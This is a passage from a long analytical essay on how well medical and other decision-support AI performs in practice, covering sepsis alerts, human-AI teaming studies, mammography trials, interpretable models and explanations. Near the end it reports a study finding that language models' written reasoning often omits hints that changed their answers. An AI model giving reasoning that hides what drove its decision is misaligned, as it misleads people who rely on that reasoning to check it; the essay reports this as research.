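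Medical records have the same gap. If a hospital biopsies only patients whose scans a physician or a model flags as suspicious, it may never learn how many tumours both missed.

### Moving to another hospital

A model can also do well where its makers tested it and badly elsewhere. A well-known example is a sepsis prediction model that hundreds of hospitals had access to, made by Epic, whose software holds patient records in many US hospitals. The usual measure for such a model is the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Guessing would score 50 percent. Epic had reported between 76 and 83 percent. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported 63 percent in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized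 Patients* (2021).

At the alert level the hospital used, the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert for 18 percent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight was correct. Part of the drop in performance came from a change in how sepsis was defined, since Epic had used billing codes and the Michigan researchers used a clinical definition. This makes the poor result somewhat less serious, but hospitals buy sepsis alarms to find patients who are clinically septic.

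In 2024, Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found a subtler problem with the same model. It scored 87 percent when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 62 percent when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, it scored 53 percent, hardly better than guessing. Physicians order blood cultures when they already suspect an infection. Much of the model's accuracy apparently came from signs of that suspicion in the record, so it depended on the judgment of the physicians it was supposed to warn.

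Epic's model was a fairly simple formula, and a modern language model may not fail in the same way. But the MAI-DxO results suggest that performance still varies from one setting to another. Syzov reports that GPT-5.5, working alone, scored 72 percent on the hard cases, while the older GPT-5 scored 78.9. With the panel, GPT-5.5 scored nearly 87 percent. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85 percent with or without the panel. A hospital that simply switched to the newer model would have done worse on the hard cases and probably better on the emergency cases, and would have known this only if it had tested the model on both.

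### Predictions that change the outcome

A hospital or bank that acts on a prediction can change whether it comes true. Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to die, and 40 of them would die under ordinary care. The hospital moves all 100 to intensive care, which saves 30 of the 40. Only ten of the flagged patients die, so the records appear to show 90 false alarms when there were really 60. If developers retrain the model on these records, it may learn to rate such patients as low-risk, as the pneumonia network did with people who had asthma.

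A model can also look better than it is. If a bank charges higher interest to people with poor scores, their loans become harder to repay, so more of these borrowers default and the scores appear correct. In 2025, Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that this can happen in medicine too. If physicians withhold a treatment from patients with poor predicted outcomes, those patients may do badly because they went without it. Using the model then harms patients, even though it still ranks them accurately.

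Researchers call such predictions performative. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey of the field, conjectures that every significant social prediction problem is performative to some degree. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) extends this to all predictions that models make about people, which seems too strong. If a model classifies a scan as showing a tumour, what the hospital does next doesn't affect whether the classification was correct. The problem is serious for predictions of future events that the decision-maker can influence, such as death, default or reoffending.

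In the extreme case, predictions can be perfectly calibrated, meaning that outcomes occur as often as predicted, and still be useless. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that such predictions can fail to explain any of the differences between people. A job centre might predict that every client has a 50 percent chance of finding work, and therefore give everyone the same help. If half of them find work, the prediction was exactly right. But the centre has learned nothing about who needed more help, and might have got more people into work by predicting something else.

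*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu et al., 2025) concludes that researchers should evaluate a prediction as part of an intervention, by measuring how it changes decisions and what then happens to people. It warns that institutions that only maximise accuracy may fail to improve outcomes, or may harm the people they mean to help.

This can happen even with a good model. Suppose a hospital can give a drug to 100 people. One group of patients has a 90 percent risk of death that the drug can't reduce, and another has a 30 percent risk that the drug halves. A model that predicts death accurately will rank the first group higher. If the hospital treats the patients at highest risk, it saves nobody, while treating 100 people from the second group would save about 15. The hospital needed to predict whom the drug would help rather than who was most likely to die.

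### High averages and unreliable answers

An accuracy figure is an average over many cases, often with the model run only once on each. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such a figure can hide. The researchers wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They arranged the questions in 136 groups of four, with only small changes within each group, and put every question to 18 models six times.

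The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. The researchers then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, and small gaps between models became large. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points on 16 in a row.

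Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and half from questions that it got right only on some runs. A physician can catch some of the inconsistent errors by running the model again, but not the consistent ones. Success on one question was also a weak guide to success on a similar one. In most groups of similar questions where a leading model failed, only one question caused trouble. So seeing a model handle several similar scans correctly gives a physician less reassurance about the next one than it may seem to.

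These questions are unrelated to medicine, and the study kept only those that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Sixteen correct answers in a row is also a very demanding standard. The people who tried the original question in each group were right 90.8 percent of the time, below the best models' single-try scores, and the study did not test whether those people were consistent. Someone with an independent 90.8 percent chance of answering each question correctly would get 16 in a row right only about one time in five. The study therefore gives no reason to think that people are more reliable than the best models.

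The study gives some support to weighing a model's answer together with a person's. The kinds of question that were hardest for people tended to be easiest for models, and the reverse. Models did worst on questions about images, while people did worst on logic and arithmetic. If the same is true of physicians and diagnostic models, they will make fewer of the same errors, and a second reading by a human will be more useful. The researchers were looking for things that models get wrong, though, so their choice of questions may exaggerate the contrast.

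### What would be convincing

In *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors* (2024), Jojanneke Drogt and colleagues argue that many such claims are too vague, leave out the context, and rest on weak evidence. By their standards, a better summary of the MAI-DxO study than "AI outperforms doctors" is that the system named the right diagnosis more often than generalists who worked alone with reference books, on simulated versions of published cases. A hospital could use this more specific summary to see how its own situation differs.

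A hospital deciding whether to follow a model would want the kind of trial London proposes, run on its own patients in the order they arrive, including the many who turn out to have nothing serious. The trial should include a specialist if the hospital normally sends hard cases to one, and it must include physicians if they will have the final say. The researchers should choose at random which patients' care follows the model, report misses and false alarms separately, and decide beforehand how much worse a miss is. They should also follow up the patients the model cleared. Someone has to repeat at least part of this whenever the developer changes the model or the hospital starts using it on different patients.

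Microsoft's next study will supply some of this. According to Syzov, patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston will receive their usual care, and those who agree will also talk to MAI-DxO. The researchers will then compare its recommendations with the physicians'. This will show how well the system works with real patients, who may be frightened, confused or healthy. But because physicians will still treat everyone, the study can't show whether patients would do better if the hospital followed the system's advice. It makes sense to run this study first, since few people would want a hospital to act on that advice without such a check.

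Human decision-makers have rarely had to pass any of these tests. Most physicians don't know their own sensitivity and specificity, and most judges have never seen figures on how the people they released behaved. In a study published in 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues gave 115 American pathologists breast biopsies that an expert panel had already classified. The pathologists agreed with the panel 75 percent of the time, but only 48 percent of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that are not cancer but raise the risk of it. In a later study, some of the same pathologists reviewed the same slides at least nine months later. When they had called a slide atypia the first time, they did so again only about half the time.

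The other problems apply to people as well. A physician who moves from a cancer centre to a village practice will see far fewer patients with cancer and may at first diagnose it too often. A doctor who gives up on a patient too early may never find out that the patient could have lived.

Knowing little about the physicians' accuracy doesn't strengthen the evidence for the model's. But a hospital can learn more about both fairly easily by giving its physicians and the model the same few hundred old scans, from patients whose later health it knows, and counting what each missed.

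## Whether decisions improve when people use a more accurate model

A hospital may find that its model reads old scans better than its physicians do. But if the physicians still make the final decision, patients' care depends on what they decide after seeing the model's output, which a test on old scans doesn't measure. Physicians may ignore the model when it is right or follow it when it is wrong, and either can cancel out the model's advantage.

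### Ignoring good advice

Schemmer and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people recruited online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants judged each review on their own, then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. They earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The 100 participants who saw the prediction without an explanation were right 55.5 percent of the time before seeing it and 53.9 percent afterwards.

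The researchers wanted to see how people handled bad advice as well as good, so they chose reviews such that the model was right about only half of them. Someone who always followed the model would have scored 50 percent. Buijsman cites the experiment as a case in which people wasted the advice of a much better system, but that is a little unfair to the participants, because the model's 86 percent accuracy was on the full set of reviews.

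When participants disagreed with the model, they gave up their own answer 28 percent of the time if they were right and the model was wrong, and 30 percent of the time if they were wrong and the model was right. These rates are nearly equal, which means participants could hardly tell good advice from bad.

If the advice really were right 86 percent of the time, participants who switched at the same rates would get about 65 reviews in 100 right, assuming their errors were independent of the model's. That is nine more than on their own, but 21 fewer than if they had copied the model. Real users might do better, because these participants weren't told how accurate the model was, and people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it.

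### Following a model too readily

People also accept advice they should reject. Buijsman describes a game in which Klingbeil and colleagues found that people followed an AI's advice even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong advice only about 40 percent of the time, with or without an explanation.

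*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper by Dell'Acqua, argues that more accurate models can make decisions worse because they give people less reason to pay attention. In its mathematical model, a recruiter can either copy an AI aid's verdict on a job applicant or make the effort to check, which always reveals the truth. The recruiter checks only when the aid leaves enough doubt to make the effort worthwhile. If an aid gives a clear verdict on 40 of 100 applicants and is right about 95 percent of those, the recruiter copies 40 verdicts, two of them wrong, and checks the other 60, so 98 decisions are correct. With a better aid that gives equally reliable verdicts on 80 applicants, the recruiter copies 80 verdicts, four of them wrong, and checks only 20, so 96 decisions are correct.

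This result depends on the recruiter's checks always being right. If a recruiter who checks is right only 72 percent of the time, the first aid leads to about 81 correct decisions and the second, better aid to about 90.

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 applicants for a software job on mathematical ability alone, so he could check the judgments against the applicants' scores on an international skills test. The first 12 applicants were for practice. He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without an aid or with one of three aids, and told those with an aid how accurate it was.

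| Aid | Accuracy of the aid alone | Accuracy of recruiters using it |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 72% |
| Weaker | 75% | 75% |
| Better | 85% | 74% |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% |

In the table, decisions were about one percentage point worse with the better aid, a gap that could easily arise by chance. Other writers often report it as showing that the better aid produced worse decisions. The gap was larger on a second score that also counted recruiters' confidence, but its statistical significance was only borderline. There is much firmer evidence that recruiters put in more effort with the weaker aid. They spent about 30 seconds on each applicant, compared with roughly 20 for recruiters with the better aid or none.

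Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters using an aid that was 85 percent accurate were right only 74 percent of the time, so they would have done better on this task by relying on the aid more. He also points out that the instructions described the better aid as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well". This wording may have changed how recruiters behaved, regardless of how accurate the aids were.

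The results for the perfect aid support Collins. Dell'Acqua told those recruiters that it was right more than 99 percent of the time, and they still overruled it often enough to get about 15 percent of decisions wrong. Experienced recruiters gained less from it than inexperienced ones. Dell'Acqua's concern is still reasonable for tasks in which an attentive person can do better than the machine, such as noticing a lorry that a car's software has missed, but guessing people's maths scores from a short CV is probably not such a task.

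### Results across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. To compare results on different scales, the paper uses Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

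On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better alone than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better alone, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. People made the decisions in more than 95 percent of the systems in the data, which suggests that the usual plan of giving professionals a more accurate model and letting them decide tends to produce worse decisions than the model would alone.

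Two tasks from a single study show the split. The AI was right 73 percent of the time on both.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If errors were independent, people and the AI would disagree about 36 birds in 100. To reach 90 percent accuracy, participants must have chosen the right answer in about 31 of those disagreements. On the same assumption, they would disagree with the AI about 48 hotel reviews in 100 and choose the right answer in about 29 of them. Siding with the AI every time would have made them right in 33. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Their explanation fits both results, but they did not test it directly. If it is right, a model tends to be most accurate relative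 to its users where they are worst at correcting it.

Most of those experiments predate modern chatbots, so *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) uses AI agents to find and combine new studies of generative AI as they appear. By October 2026 the agents had gathered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. AI agents can misread studies, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. But this pattern is much the same as the earlier one, and it comes from an almost entirely different set of studies.

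Results vary widely around these averages, and the experiments may have used poor ways of combining people and AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that the typical participant had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten of the papers included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. In those conditions, people working with AI performed an estimated 0.12 above the better of the person or the AI alone, compared with 0.17 below it when people got no feedback. Both estimates are too uncertain to rule out zero. The best results came when people got both feedback and explanations of the AI's output.

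People plausibly need to see a model fail before they can learn when it fails, but no experiment in the set randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways. Even with feedback, Goldberg's judges never became as accurate as his formula, and many professionals get little feedback.

### Physicians with a chatbot

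*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial led from Stanford University in which 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76 percent for physicians with GPT-4 and 74 percent for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

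Physicians who could consult GPT-4, which scored 92 percent by itself, barely improved. They may never have seen its best answers, because the researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 and supplied the full case each time, while the physicians typed whatever they liked. The 92 percent is also uncertain, since it comes from three runs through six cases. The estimate of GPT-4's lead over physicians without it ranges from 2 to 30 points.

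The result may have occurred because physicians prompted GPT-4 poorly, held on to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that the trial tested none of these explanations and that its result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026) tested 70 other physicians on the same six cases with the same scoring. The physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner. Some saw its answer first. Others wrote their own answers, pasted them in with the case, and then saw a comparison that listed where the two agreed and disagreed and criticised both. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 85 percent, those who saw it second averaged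 82, and those using only ordinary references scored 75. The AI alone scored between 87 and 90 percent, depending on the measure, but the difference between its score and those of the physicians who used it could be due to chance.

Since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials, the improvement probably came from how physicians used it. In the second trial, after a short demonstration, they pasted in the whole case and did not have to think of good questions. The AI also gave them more options than they needed, offering five diagnoses and seven next steps when the answer sheet asked for three of each. More of the physicians were also used to chatbots, with 39 percent using them weekly, compared with 16 percent in the first trial. Because all of this changed at once, nobody can say how much each change contributed.

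Another problem with the 82 percent is that some of the gain could have come from looking at the case again, since the 75 percent baseline is the same physicians' first answers, given before they saw the AI's. The group that saw the AI's answer first had a larger gain, and it doesn't have this problem because its baseline came from different physicians.

A physician who pasted each case into the AI and copied its answer would have scored at least as well as the average participant, so the average score doesn't show that physicians added anything to the AI's answers. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's input, that input improved the final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. This is a net benefit, but it mostly shows physicians moving towards the AI's answers.

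The AI's diagnoses also shifted towards the physicians'. Its list included all three of the physicians' diagnoses 3 percent of the time when it received only the case, and 48 percent of the time when it also received their answers, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. A physician who wants an independent opinion should therefore wait for the chatbot's answer before sharing their own.

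In a related trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians answered questions about patient management, many with no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored more than 6 points higher than those with ordinary references. The GPT-4 group used the standard chatbot, so a custom tool is not always necessary. GPT-4 alone again did about as well as the physicians who used it.

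### Giving the model a different job

In most of these experiments, a person and a model both answer the whole question, and the person picks between the answers. Swedish breast-screening researchers instead changed who reads which mammograms. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and if either flags it, a panel of radiologists decides whether to call the woman back for more tests.

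In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which Karin Dembrower and colleagues published in 2023, two radiologists and an AI system each read mammograms from 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital. If any of the three flagged a mammogram, it went to a panel, so the researchers could work out how many cancers each combination of readers would have found.

| First readers | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
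| One radiologist and the AI | 261 |
| The AI alone | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the AI | 269 |

When the AI replaced one of the two radiologists, screening found slightly more cancers and called back about 4 percent fewer women. The table's label "The AI alone" is somewhat misleading, because the panel still decided whom to call back. The second radiologist's reading added eight cancers to the 261, but a hospital would have to pay for more than 55,000 readings to find them.

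A later analysis by the same group found that the panel called back about 5 percent of women whose mammograms only the AI had flagged, compared with 14 percent of those whose mammograms only one radiologist had flagged. Among the women called back, 22 percent of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with about 3 percent of those flagged only by one radiologist. The panel may have been very good at picking out the AI's correct flags, or it may have been too quick to dismiss the rest. To tell which, researchers would need to know how many of the women it did not call back were later found to have cancer.

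The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, and the system marked suspicious areas to help them. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the ordinary screening group. The AI group required 44 percent fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

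Finding more cancers at screening isn't always good, since some would never have harmed anyone. The final results, which Jessie Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, therefore also include interval cancers, which are found between screenings. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that screening with AI was not clearly worse on this measure, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5 percent in the AI group and 73.8 percent in the other, and specificity was 98.5 percent in both.

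Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were diagnosed during the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have appeared later, when they were harder to treat, and some might never have caused harm. The trial can't yet distinguish between these two kinds or show whether fewer women died. It also had no AI-only group, so it can't show how much the radiologists added. But it measured what happened to patients in a working screening programme, so it is much better evidence for a hospital than a comparison on stored images.

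The design also fits a pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, where people and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task. The studies behind this pattern were not set up to test it, and the 2024 analysis found only three experiments that divided the work in advance. MASAI used the risk score to assign a second radiologist to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, so radiologists did not have to decide case by case how far to trust the AI and how much attention to give each mammogram.

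### Losing practice

An hour-long trial can't show how using a model for years affects people. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. It compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

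The 19 physicians were all experienced, and a drop of six percentage points would mean many missed adenomas. They may have come to rely on the system to show them where to look. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign physicians to use AI, so something else may have changed, such as the patients or the number of procedures each physician did in a day.

One of the study's own figures supports this doubt. After the centres introduced AI, physicians who were using it found adenomas in about 25 percent of patients, also below the earlier 28.4 percent. Loss of skill could explain why physicians did worse without the AI, but it is a less natural explanation for why they did worse with it. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The study is a good reason to run a longer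 randomised study, but it is weak evidence of how much skill physicians lose.

If the loss is real, its importance depends on whether physicians will need the skill. A physician who always has a working system may not be much worse off, but one who has to work without it during a software failure, or who is supposed to catch its mistakes, would be. A hospital could therefore find that its physicians correct a new model well, and that finding could no longer be true of the same physicians five years later.

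### When a human check is worth having

A human check improves accuracy when the person can see something the model can't, or is good enough at the task to recognise its mistakes, as with the birds. It tends to reduce accuracy when the person has the same information as the model and a worse record, and can overrule it freely, as the recruiters show most clearly. The *JAMA* essay's prediction that AI alone may eventually outperform physicians who use it is therefore quite plausible for such tasks. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, the essay predicts that AI will work without a physician in some parts of care by 2030.

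To find out whether physicians and a model do better together than either does alone, a hospital has to measure all three: the physicians, the model, and the physicians using the model. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in *AutoAnalysis* included the AI alone, so most of them can show that AI helps people but can't show whether people improve on the AI's decisions.

The hospital also has to decide what the physician's check can change. In the example of 100 scans, the model caught nine of the ten abnormal ones and the physician caught six. If the hospital investigates every scan that either one flags, and their errors are independent, together they will catch 9.6 abnormal scans on average, but false alarms will rise from nine to about 17. If the physician can instead clear scans that the model has flagged, there will be fewer false alarms but more missed disease. The Swedish panels help catch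 some of the additional abnormal scans without all of the additional false alarms, but they take radiologists' time.

Having a person check a model's output serves purposes besides accuracy. A patient may want someone who can give reasons, hear an objection and take responsibility. A person may also notice that a model has started to fail, such as after a software update or a change in the patient population. A physician who approves every output in a few seconds does none of this well, but one who rereads every scan and can freely overrule the model may replace some correct diagnoses with wrong ones.

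A smaller check may be enough, at least for spotting a failing model. A hospital could have physicians read one scan in twenty before seeing the model's output. Reading those scans would keep the physicians in practice, and the hospital could compare their readings with the model's to see whether the model was getting worse. On the other nineteen, the hospital could let physicians overrule the model only when they have information it lacks.

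## Whether explanations help, and whether they cost accuracy

A physician who disagrees with a model might better judge which of them is right if they could see how the model reached its answer. There are several ways to show this, and they work very differently.

Suppose a bank gives a loan applicant 2 points for missing a payment in the past year, 1 point for debts above half their income, and 1 point for less than two years in their current job. It refuses anyone with 3 points or more. This model is readable because an applicant who missed a payment and has high debts can redo the exact calculation that led to the refusal.

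If the bank replaces the points with a neural network that uses 200 facts about each applicant, nobody can follow the calculation, so engineers compute an explanation afterwards. They might fit a simple model, such as the points rule, to the network's decisions. If the rule gives the same decision as the network on 90 of 100 applications, it misdescribes the network on the other ten. It may also give the wrong reason for decisions among the 90, because the network may have refused people for living in a postcode where many residents have high debts, rather than for their own debts. Engineers can instead estimate how much each fact contributed to a decision (feature scores). For a network that reads scans, they can colour the parts of a scan that most affected the output (a heat map).

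A large language model could read the same application and write out its reasoning before giving a decision. That text is another output of an opaque model and may omit something that affected the decision, even though it looks like the reasons an employee might give.

### Whether readable models are less accurate

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that, at least for structured data, a readable model need not be less accurate, though many people assume it must be. Structured data means tables of facts that each have a clear meaning, such as age or income.

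Rudin's best-known example compares COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, with three rules that a computer found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. The two methods had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. The rules also leave less room for clerical mistakes. If staff enter 130 facts per form with a 1 percent error rate for each, about 73 percent of forms will contain a mistake.

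This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because COMPAS isn't a complicated model. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its maker published it. The comparison shows that courts gain little accuracy from a secret formula, but it doesn't settle whether a neural network could do better. Rudin also cites more relevant studies, in which more complex methods predicted reoffending about as well as readable ones.

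Readable models can also become more accurate because people can see what is wrong with them. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods' performance differed by at most 1 percent. Reading the models helped the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions much more.

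*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested several interpretable and several black-box models on two prediction tasks. The first was which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could tutor up to a quarter of them. The second was which of about 21,600 houses in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could inspect up to a quarter of them.

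| Task | Measure | Best opaque model | Best readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Students | Correct among the top quarter | 77% | 77% |
| Houses | Accuracy | 89% | 88% |
| Houses | Correct among the top quarter | 85% | 78% |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, but the opaque model did clearly better at the top of the list, and the assessors can visit only those houses. If they inspected 1,000 houses, they would find about 70 more of the right ones using the opaque model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar result from 16 tasks in drug research, where opaque models were slightly more accurate than readable ones.

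Bell and colleagues also tested whether people understood the readable models better. They asked 168 people working in education and 168 in property to predict a model's output and name the fact that most affected it. Participants did about as well with opaque models as with readable ones, and found the readable ones more confusing. When they saw a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions, they often chose the fact at the top, even when another fact mattered more.

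That is a useful warning against calling a model readable without testing it on its readers, but it weakens Rudin's argument less than it seems to. Everyone in the survey saw a list of the facts that mattered most overall, so even the opaque models came with some explanation. The whole survey also took people about ten minutes, whereas an auditor with a week could learn much more from a decision tree than from a model that nobody can follow.

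Large language models have narrowed the range of decisions to which Rudin's argument applies. In 2018 Rudin had yet to find a high-stakes decision that needed a fully opaque model. That position is hard to maintain for diagnosis from a conversation or a long medical record, because a points-based rule can't process free text. A hospital could use a language model to turn the record into a table and then apply an interpretable rule to the table, much as Meehl's formulas could use a psychologist's recorded impressions, but the way the model extracted the information would still be opaque.

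Rudin's argument is still strong for loans and bail, where the decision-maker already has a table of facts. Rudin proposes that companies introducing opaque models should have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. This would be a small burden on them, and a bank could then see how much accuracy, if any, it gained by using the opaque model.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

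Wang and Yin (*Are Explanations Helpful?*, 2021) had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend and 561 predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. Each participant judged 32 cases and could change each answer after seeing a model's prediction. Some saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four kinds of explanation, such as feature scores or the most similar past cases. The explanations had quite different effects on the two tasks. On the forest task, which people knew less about, many of them did not help people understand the model, notice when it was unsure, or judge when to follow it.

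Both sides of the debate cite this experiment. Buijsman lists it among studies in which explanations barely improved people's decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites it because explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change. Both may be right, since people can learn to predict a model's output without learning to recognize when it is wrong.

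Myura Nagendran and colleagues reported a similar result in 2023 with 86 intensive care doctors, who chose drug doses for patients described on a screen. A model's suggested dose changed what they prescribed, but adding feature scores to the suggestion made no further difference. Doctors who said they found the explanations more useful were no more or less likely to be influenced by them.

In another experiment, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 clinicians with a deliberately biased model. The model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The explanations therefore failed to protect the clinicians but didn't cause the harm, although *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) presents the 9.1-point drop as evidence that transparency can backfire.

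Feature scores may help so little because users still have to do most of the checking. A bank employee who learns that "debts" contributed most to a refusal still has to find out whether the debts are real and large enough to matter.

### When an answer is cheap to check

Explanations have helped more when they made wrong answers easy to spot. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. When the maze was hard, people followed wrong answers less often if the AI also showed its route, because following a route is much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were harder to use worked less well. People were more careful when they were offered more money for correct answers. Buijsman reports that Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025) also reduced overreliance and improved performance with explanations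 designed to make the AI's answers easier to check.

Buijsman also describes an experiment by Spatola (2024) in which people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, and others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, which helped them while it was accurate. When it began to make more mistakes, they kept relying on it just as much, and those who had relied on it most did worst.

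Vasconcelos and colleagues think people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain from it, as the recruiters do in Dell'Acqua's model. Suppose a wrong loan decision costs a bank $200 and the bank's AI is wrong 5 percent of the time. A check that always finds the error is worth $10 on average. If an employee costs $36 an hour and needs half an hour to go through a file, the check costs $18, which is more than it's worth. If an explanation points to one debt that the employee can confirm in five minutes, the check costs $3 and is worth doing.

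If the model improves until it is wrong only 1 percent of the time, the check is worth $2, and even five minutes is too long to spend on it. So as a model gets more accurate, its answers must be quicker to check for checking to remain worthwhile, and people are sometimes right to stop checking a good model. But a missed cancer does far more harm than a $200 loss, so a hospital should keep checking at much higher levels of accuracy than the bank.

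How hard it is to check an AI's output also depends on who does the checking. Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which heat maps made radiologists 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than an unexplained system did. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. A heat map doesn't show why an area looks suspicious, but a radiologist can examine that area and judge for themselves, which someone without their training couldn't do.

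### The reasoning that language models write

A language model's written reasoning is easier to read than a heat map, but it doesn't always mention what led to the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested this by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint led a model to change its answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39 percent.

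Those models are old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. But a bank could run the same kind of test on the model it uses by submitting an application twice with only the applicant's name changed. If the decision changes but the written reasoning mentions only debts both times, the reasoning has left out a cause of the decision.

How much it matters whether an explanation gives the model's true reasons depends on what the reader wants from it. If the explanation states that an applicant's debts are 60 percent of their income and the limit is 50 percent, an employee can check both figures in the file whether or not they led to the model's decision, just as a mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone thought of it. But someone who wants to know how the model will treat the next applicant, or whether it relies on something it shouldn't, needs to know what caused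 the decision.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether written reasoning helps specialists. They gave each of 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, and every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other groups saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with brief comments, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw brief comments.

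Spitzer and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct its errors, but their figures only weakly support this. Asking for the reasoning also raised GPT-4's own accuracy from 75 to 80 percent, which could explain much of the benefit. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but it was no longer significant in the cases where GPT-4 had been right in every format or wrong in every format.

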